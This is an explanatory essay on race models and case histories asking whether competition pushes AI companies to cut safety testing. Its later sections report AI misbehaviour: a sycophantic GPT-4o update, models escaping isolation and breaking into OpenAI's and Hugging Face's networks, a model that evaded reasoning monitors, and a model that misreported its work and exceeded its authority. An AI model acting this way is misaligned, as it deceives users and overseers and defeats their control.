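In the model, the stronger team's safety level depends on whether the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If each team knows only its own, it sets its safety at half its capability, so the stronger team chooses 0.4 and runs a 60% risk. If both teams know both numbers, the stronger team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, which is 0.3, and the risk is 70%. Its score is then 0.5, which the weaker team can match only by dropping every precaution, and it would gain nothing by doing so. If the weaker team's capability were 0.7, the stronger team's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the risk would rise to 90%.

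The table gives the average risk of disaster that the model's formulas imply. Unless a row says otherwise, µ and e are both 1.

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ of 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, as does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more and haste less. Extra teams usually add risk, but not always. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two. In that case only weak teams take chances, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

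These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows µ or e for a real AI company. The model also assumes that the race has a finish line and that the winner takes everything. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They add that late entrants to a market often do better than the first company, because they can learn from its research and mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less, and companies are under less pressure to cut safety.

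Askell and colleagues also list conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, including having little to lose if the others don't reciprocate. A firm facing an existential competitive threat has a lot to lose, because it may not survive if it slows down alone.

### Rivals that can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real companies see each other's releases and can change pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a fraction g of that maximum, regardless of what the firms do. A disaster can happen only after the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. From then on, it could strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

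A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. The two firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to match safety research. In the simplest version, the danger is a constant rate λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Two thresholds then decide the outcome:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, only pacing can last;
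- if λ is in between, either can happen.

When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's extra progress offsets part of the gain from its own. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms do better by racing. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down alone lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α, since the rival's progress hurts it either way.

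Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15% and g is one half. The firms then race if the danger is below 2.5% a year and pace if it is above 10%. Between those figures, both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Even above 10%, a firm that is already far ahead of safety research may keep racing, because waiting for that research to catch up would take too long.

In this version, a more threatening rival (a higher β) lowers the first threshold and doesn't change the second. This makes pacing easier to sustain, because a race that damages both firms gives both a reason to avoid it. The firms in this model are never in danger of closing, since one that falls behind earns less but stays in business, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that fear makes firms reckless. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favors racing when the danger grows as the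 leader pulls further ahead of safety, and a firm that expects to close is impatient in this sense.

Pacing also depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. Suppose the firms in the same example discount future profits at 10% a year and the danger is 3% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing then breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for more than about 11 months, because it will have built a lasting lead by the time its rival reacts. The limit rises to about 4.7 years if the danger is 5% a year, and secrecy makes no difference if the danger is above 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track a company's unreleased models.

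Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Fudenberg and Koh about openness. In Armstrong's model, teams can't respond to each other over time, so openness only helps a team judge whether a gamble is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if they can see it happen. Since AI companies release several models a year, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, at least until the race nears its end, if it has one.

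*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a less hopeful model, in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. A player suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss doesn't affect the choice between moving first and letting a rival do so. The models reach different results because in Fudenberg and Koh's, holding back makes a disaster less likely. The danger there depends on the most advanced firm, and that firm can stop. If a rival would build the same dangerous system a month later, a pause achieves little, and the less hopeful result looks more plausible.

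### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competitors affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The result assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that the industry's resources are fixed, so a new competitor brings no extra money for safety.

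When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose every firm would lose 200 in a disaster, and the firms already racing have a 60% chance of causing one. A firm that stays out expects to lose 120. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 62%, but if there is no disaster, it has a one in four chance of winning a prize worth 100. Its expected loss falls to 114.5, so it joins.

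The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer because the firms spend part of the money on safety, but in a crowded race they make it more dangerous. A company's wealth therefore doesn't guarantee caution, which fits what happened at Uber and Cruise.

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much slower companies would go without rivals. It models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

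Gan separates two reasons why the labs go too fast. One is the contest, in which a faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize. The other is that each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed might cause. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. The contest's share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes, and the average over both orders is 65%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the figures imply that removing the contest second would close only about 19% of the gap.

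Even these shares rest on the large assumption that rivalry explains all the risk-taking that the model's other motives don't. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into making AI more capable. In the model, a lab would move at that pace only if it were willing to accept 8.3 percentage points of added cumulative hazard (roughly, the chance of disaster added up month by month) for each month it saves. Impatience and disregard for other labs' losses account for only 0.75 points, so Gan set the strength of the contest to supply the rest. Overconfidence, investors' demands or a sincere belief that powerful AI will save lives could also account for the remainder, but their effects would show up in the model as rivalry.

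The labs in Gan's model also hold their safety effort fixed and choose only how much to spend on capability. They leave too little time for safety research, which is different from dropping a safety test. If one lab slows down unilaterally, the others slow down by less than it does. The University of Chicago article argues, more optimistically, that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to slow down by slowing down too.

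Ordinary product competition is a reason to expect more care from AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in a customer chatbot. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice costs its agency money, so an agency with a safer chatbot takes business from the others, as in Daughety and Reinganum's model. If two agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's equations imply that the rival loses four sales for every ten the safer agency gains.

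Those stolen sales generally lead competing agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profit. But the provider may spend too little, because its fees don't capture all the benefit of a safer model. A frontier AI developer is in the provider's position. Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and assumes that firms pay for the accidents they cause and gain nothing by finishing first. The result is a fair guide to whether competition will reduce rude or misleading answers, but it is of little use for predicting whether a company will skip a test for dangerous capabilities to launch before a rival.

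### An experiment with 338 players

The models assume that companies calculate their best move, which frightened people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and had them play in pairs as rival companies in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

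In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

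The winner could then lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk if the maximum was 60%.

These rules reward a small cut in safety even when the risk is high. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. The race is so close that half a step can decide it, so a player who switches to Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. At the 90% maximum risk, that player has a 10% chance of losing the prize, for an expected 99 units.

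Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did so 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices, and it didn't. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played Unsafe more often, at 64.0%, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

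The remaining findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. In the main regressions, the strongest predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that the player would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Some of this apparent imitation may reflect differences between pairs. The researchers also ran the statistical model they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that model, the player's own last move was the strongest predictor, and the effect of the opponent's move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

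The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe. This result is significant only when the analysis controls for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with the control, p = 0.113 without it).

The pattern also depends on the player's own last move. After two Safe moves, each extra step of lead is associated with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe, but after two Unsafe moves, the same estimates imply about 23% higher odds. In the simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of race position across all situations, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

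One problem is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so habitually reckless players tend to lead. This could hide a real tendency for others to gamble when they fall behind. Controlling for the first-round choice is a reasonable correction, but that choice only partly captures a player's habit. Falling behind may make people less careful, but the experiment doesn't show that it "drives" unsafe choices, so the title claims more than the data support.

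The experiment also can't show whether competition makes people act less safely, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. The threat was mild, since a losing player missed a £2 prize but kept the earnings from each round. The danger fell only on the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt people outside the race.

### Leader, laggard or close rival?

Professional athletes compete for higher stakes. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and at world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A heavier weight earns a better score but is more likely to result in a failed lift. Lifters must announce each weight before attempting it, so the researchers could see how much risk each lifter meant to take as well as whether the lift succeeded.

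Lifters took the least risk in first place and more with each lower rank down to sixth, where they attempted about 1.8 kilograms more than they would have in first. That is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Lifters just behind the medals have a good reason to gamble. Below sixth place they became more cautious again, and after 17th, where a gamble would probably gain them nothing, they took no more risk than the leader.

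The study is strong because it compares the same athletes at different ranks, but it is less useful here because only the lifter bears the consequences of a failed lift. Other contests don't always show the pattern. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments* used a natural experiment with professional teams and found no support for the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risk in the final stage.

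In most of the theoretical models, a clear leader has the least reason to cut safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader can choose total safety if its lead is at least as large as e, the model's measure of enmity between teams. Askell and colleagues draw on economic research to argue that in perpetual races, too, a larger gap gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader may stop and let the follower catch up, provided that safety research isn't too far behind.

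A leader with a rival close behind, by contrast, takes few precautions. With full information and e at 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. The weaker team cuts further, to zero, but only the winner's precautions count, so the danger comes from the close race lowering the leader's safety level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower also races at full speed without adding to the risk, because the risk depends on the most advanced firm.

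The weightlifting results and research on the inverted U, which finds that laggards become discouraged, suggest that a firm far behind may not gamble. We would therefore expect the most dangerous safety cuts from two or more companies close together in the lead, especially if each thinks it would not survive losing. A company further behind might cut just as deeply if it still saw a chance of catching up.

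But Armstrong and colleagues' model and Fudenberg and Koh's may understate the risk from laggards, because in both only the leading system can cause a disaster. In Gan's model a catastrophe can start at any lab, which seems more realistic. Uber's self-driving cars were hundreds of times worse than Waymo's by the industry's main measure when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. An AI developer well behind the frontier could likewise release a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack.

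## Have AI companies cut safety work when rivals threatened them?

Google was the first large incumbent to see a rival's AI threaten its main business. Its researchers had done much of the work behind modern chatbots, but until late 2022 the company kept its own chatbots from the general public, partly because it worried about putting such a system inside a search engine. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's leaders declared an internal "code red," and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search, according to Goldman (2025). Search brought in more than half the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which made about $60 billion in profit that year. Google's leaders were therefore frightened while the company had plenty of money, and the studies of factories and airlines provide the least evidence about firms in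 that position.

### Google lowers the bar for Bard

Google responded to ChatGPT with a chatbot called Bard, which it opened to the public in March 2023. The fullest account of the launch is *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal. It drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

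In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that upheld the company's AI principles and suggested that Google might need to make some compromises to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness in several areas before release. A product would still need 100% on child safety, but on "fairness," Google's word for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough instead of 99%. If those scores measured the share of answers that passed, the lower threshold would allow 15 to 20 times as many failures.

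Employees who tried Bard before its launch criticized it harshly. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving answers could kill someone. In February, nearly 7,000 people inside the company saw a message asking managers not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation saying Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled it, but Gennai said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

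The timing, the benefit to the company and the records make this a stronger case than Uber or Boeing. Google reconsidered its standards within about a month of ChatGPT's appearance, the change let it move faster, and Gennai, who was in charge of the standards, gave faster releases as the reason. Her quoted remarks don't name OpenAI, but Google wanted to go faster because of OpenAI's product. The safety margin also literally shrank, because a manager proposed a lower limit and Google then launched despite its reviewers' objections.

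The comparison test is harder. Google's earlier caution is a useful baseline, since the company held back when it felt secure. But besides threatening Google, ChatGPT showed it that huge numbers of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. Employees said Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive flaws in anything labeled an experiment. Even a company that felt secure might have relaxed its standards after seeing ChatGPT's popularity. Google's ethics staff had also been weak for some time. The company had pushed out both leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by early 2021, and most ethics reviews of products were voluntary.

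Some employees thought that Google had checked Bard enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. The old standard may have been stricter than a chatbot needed, but the fact that Google relaxed it in the month after a rival threatened the company suggests that competition influenced the decision.

Haste also hurt Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard. Investors could react to this public error within a day, but nobody outside the company could see what had happened to the fairness score.

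Google now tests its most capable Gemini models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publishes model cards, though sometimes only after releasing the model. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before the model card. It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model but considered the release "experimental," the same word it had used for Bard. That November it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on severe risks. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model.

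More reporting doesn't guarantee a larger safety margin, though. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that testing before release had become harder to do reliably, because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. A company could therefore test for as long as it did in 2023 but learn less about its models.

### OpenAI's shorter tests

ChatGPT soon made OpenAI an incumbent itself. It had the world's most popular chatbot, and several richer companies were trying to take its users. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. In September 2024, Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal that the safety staff had nine days to test GPT-4o that May. Executives wanted to announce the model before Google's annual developer conference, and they announced it one day before. People familiar with the project said that staff worked 20-hour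 days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated the risk from persuasion as medium, a level at which its rules permitted a release.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had further cut the time for safety testing. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days to evaluate o3, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and insiders said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, and that one of them argued this was the time for more caution.

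Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. This is a serious answer, because automation can greatly shorten testing. If ten people each took ten minutes to write a dangerous request and grade the model's response, they would get through 2,400 requests in a 40-hour week and about 62,000 in six months. Software that handled 2,400 an hour would match the six-month total in 26 hours. Measured by the number of requests tested, a week of testing in 2025 could be far more thorough than six months in 2022.

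But automated tests mostly repeat the kinds of questions that somebody thought to ask. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the process. More computers wouldn't necessarily have helped them find those capabilities sooner.

OpenAI also faced a more specific complaint, that it had apparently left out a test it had committed to running. The test involved fine-tuning its models, or training special versions of them, for example on biological data, to find out how much they could help someone build a weapon. An ordinary model may refuse or fail at a task that a fine-tuned copy can do. Fine-tuning also requires custom data and outside experts, so automation saves less time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested only older, less capable models this way. In the safety report for o3-mini,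 a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task but gave no such result for any newer model. OpenAI replied that no common standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

A former technical employee also objected that testers had examined unfinished versions of models. OpenAI said these versions were nearly identical to the ones it released.

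Skipping a promised test on the newest models reduces the safety margin, whereas using better tools to finish the same tests sooner only shortens the schedule. Anonymous insiders linked OpenAI's general hurry to its rivals, which is some evidence of competitive pressure, but no published account links rivals to the missing fine-tuning. GPT-4 is also an imperfect baseline because it was a big leap from anything OpenAI had sold before, while some later models resembled ones the company had already studied for months. Even a developer that faced no threat from rivals would probably have shortened its tests somewhat.

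### The update that flattered people

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, behavior that researchers call sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which can encourage sycophancy because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

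Before launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version so that the company can compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it relied on the evaluations and user data over the testers' impressions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake, since OpenAI had used automated evaluations and user data to overrule the people whose job was to notice problems. His criticism challenges the defense of automation that OpenAI had just offered.

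OpenAI didn't mention a rival or a deadline in its account, though a company explaining its own mistake has little reason to bring up either. It also didn't remove a safeguard against this problem, because it had never had one. The tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (confidently making things up) mainly to track progress.

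The episode looks more like ordinary competition for customers than fear of going out of business. A chatbot company that trains its product on users' approval can become lenient without anyone deciding to, much like the vehicle-testing stations that passed more cars when they had competitors nearby. OpenAI promised afterward to treat deception, unreliability and similar behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

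### A second code red, at OpenAI

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late November 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red on December 1. In the memo, he told staff to expect "rough vibes" and economic headwinds, according to Fortune (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and wanted staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous AI agents.

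OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the code red. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the launch was not a direct result of the code red. Simo had a reason to deny that OpenAI was panicking, but the company could not have built the model from scratch in ten days. It could have dropped a test in that time, but none of the reports on the memo mentions a dropped test.

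OpenAI was worried enough to postpone income from advertising. It also postponed agents, which act on a user's behalf and are in some ways riskier than a chatbot that only talks, so its code red may at first have slowed some of its more hazardous work. Google's code red led to a discussion of lower release standards within weeks, while the known effect of OpenAI's was to move people between projects. A code red alone is therefore poor evidence that a company cut a safety margin.

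### Meta, xAI and Apple

Companies that are behind have less to protect in the new market. They might cut corners on safety to catch up, or decide that catching up isn't worth the effort. Meta, xAI and Apple were all behind OpenAI in 2025, and they behaved quite differently from one another.

Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in April 2025 that, to make its chatbots more engaging, Meta had loosened restrictions on what they could say, including by exempting romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Employees said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had pushed for this and complained of having missed out on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards. If the employees are right, this is a rare recorded case of a chief executive linking fear of rivals to a weaker protection. But Meta was making enormous profits, and Zuckerberg's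 complaint was about missing the next big product, not about the company's survival. Meta also stood to gain more attention from users rather than save time or money.

Elon Musk's company xAI launched its Grok 4 model on July 9, 2025, without a published safety report. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, a competitor, called xAI's approach irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card with results in August, about six weeks after the launch. The delay was a failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show how much testing xAI had done. No public document shows that xAI skipped safety work because of a rival. xAI was also a startup trying to break into the market, so the case isn't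 an example of an incumbent's behavior.

In March 2025, Apple postponed a more personal version of its Siri assistant that it had already advertised alongside new iPhones. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later explained that the first version wasn't reliable enough. The delay embarrassed Apple, and customers sued. Reliability isn't quite the same as safety, but the two overlap in an assistant that reads people's messages and acts inside their apps.

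Apple's managers could see the threat. Eddy Cue, a senior executive, testified in May 2025 that people might not need an iPhone in ten years because of AI. An incumbent has good reason to wait when the danger is that distant. Apple also took the other option economists describe. In January 2026 it agreed to build the new Siri on Google's Gemini, so it didn't need to win the AI race itself.

The table applies the four tests to these episodes.

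| Episode | Threat felt first | Gain | Records linking the two | Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Bard, 2022–23 | Yes | Speed | Strong | Google was more cautious before ChatGPT | Thinner margin |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, 2024 | Yes | Speed | Fair; anonymous staff cite Google's conference | Little evidence | Probably a thinner margin |
| OpenAI, o3, 2025 | Yes | Speed | Fair; anonymous insiders name rivals | Better tools explain part of it | Faster schedule, plus a thinner margin if it skipped fine-tuning |
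| OpenAI, sycophantic update, 2025 | Yes, but weak evidence | Avoided a delay | None | Little evidence | Neither; the safeguard never existed |
| OpenAI, code red, 2025 | Yes | Speed | Strong on fear, none on safety | Not needed without a cut | Faster schedule |
| Meta, chatbot limits | Partly | More use | Fair; Meta disputes them | Little evidence | Thinner margin |
| xAI, Grok 4, 2025 | Unclear | Speed | None | Little evidence | Later disclosure |
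| Apple, Siri, 2025 | Distant | None | None | Not needed without a cut | Slower schedule |

The comparison column is weak throughout because nearly every large AI company felt threatened by rivals in these years, leaving researchers almost no unthreatened developer to use as a baseline. Apple comes closest, but it is a poor comparison because its main business was selling phones.

The cuts also vary widely in importance. Google lowered its standards on bias and Meta lowered its standards on sexual content, and failures in these areas can hurt people but won't cause a catastrophe. Only the fine-tuning that OpenAI reportedly skipped was meant to test whether a model could help with biological weapons.

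### The models that stayed back

The same companies have held products back while rivals were close, which we wouldn't expect if threatened companies simply panicked. A delay is evidence against the claim that competitive threats push companies to cut safety if the company felt threatened, waiting put it at a disadvantage, and politics or commercial interest wouldn't have led to the same delay.

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 was expensive. During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced, its models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit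 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company delayed its largest planned run for longer, until August 28. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it describes great cost and delays to its research, and estimates that new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored use consumes.

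The incident also showed that OpenAI's safety margins were already thin. OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. It had also released an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before it had a test based on the break-in. When it built one, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of trials, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), although OpenAI ran those trials without the safeguards it uses in its products. Astra made no such attempts. As with sycophancy, OpenAI didn't have the test until after something had gone wrong, and no public record identifies competition as the reason.

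OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 after slowing it down to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But eWeek's article *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model sometimes avoided detection in tests of whether it could evade monitoring. OpenAI had just listed monitoring of that reasoning among Astra's additional protections. The company launched the model with this safeguard weakened, though it was strengthening others.

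Then, on September 28, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI had promised in May 2025 to treat this kind of behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, and almost 17 months later it did so with a major model.

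How much OpenAI lost by cancelling the release is hard to estimate. Zeff describes it as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety, and OpenAI did give up a more capable product in a crowded market. But GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old at the time, and OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller and cheaper model from the same generation, which Willison discusses. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the cancellation may have delayed an upgrade to OpenAI's most capable model by a month or two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, acknowledged that stricter requirements were still slowing the company's releases.

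### Who else wanted a delay?

Political pressure on OpenAI was rising before it announced its slowdown. Just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. The break-in is the more likely cause, because OpenAI had begun its pause before the announcement and one senator's threat is far from a law. But a company that expects new rules has an extra reason to look careful. Several other developers' agents had also hacked outside organizations, so OpenAI's rivals were under the same suspicion, and it risked less by slowing down than it would have without those incidents.

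The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also joined calls that September for a slower pace across the industry, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If governments required this of everyone, a company that already did the work would lose less than its rivals would. The delay therefore sets OpenAI back less than it appears to, though this doesn't make OpenAI insincere.

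OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did would anger the businesses that pay for it, and they would find out quickly. The economics of closure predicts that even a threatened firm keeps safeguards against such harm. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore better evidence that OpenAI protects its customers than that it would delay a model that could harm other people years later.

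Other delays have mixed motives too. In March 2026 OpenAI halted work on a sexually explicit chatbot, saying it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) calls the project another "side quest" in its subheading, and OpenAI might have dropped it to concentrate on its main product even if it had no safety concerns.

Uber and Cruise also became careful after they had hurt someone, while they were still behind their rivals. OpenAI's caution after the Hugging Face break-in follows the same pattern, so it is weak evidence of what a threatened company does when it hasn't had an accident. Two earlier decisions are better evidence.

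In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general sale because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was less sure that the model was better at finding them in practice. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

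Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales, a noticeable loss for a company that had money to raise and strong rivals. But it also gained publicity for having a model too powerful to sell, and close relationships with the organizations that used it. Race models predict that a clear leader can wait. Being seven months ahead of a trend doesn't mean Anthropic was that far ahead of OpenAI or Google, but its managers probably didn't think a two-month delay would ruin the company.

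The other decision came in the summer of 2025, when Altman postponed for a second time the release of OpenAI's first openly downloadable model in years, to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote, as Samaa TV reported. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) Chinese companies then led the market for such models, so OpenAI had reason to hurry. It released the model in early August, less than a month later. In the meantime, it had trained special versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking. Insiders said it had skipped much the same kind of test on its newer commercial models that spring.

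## What do AI companies' safety rules allow when a rival moves first?

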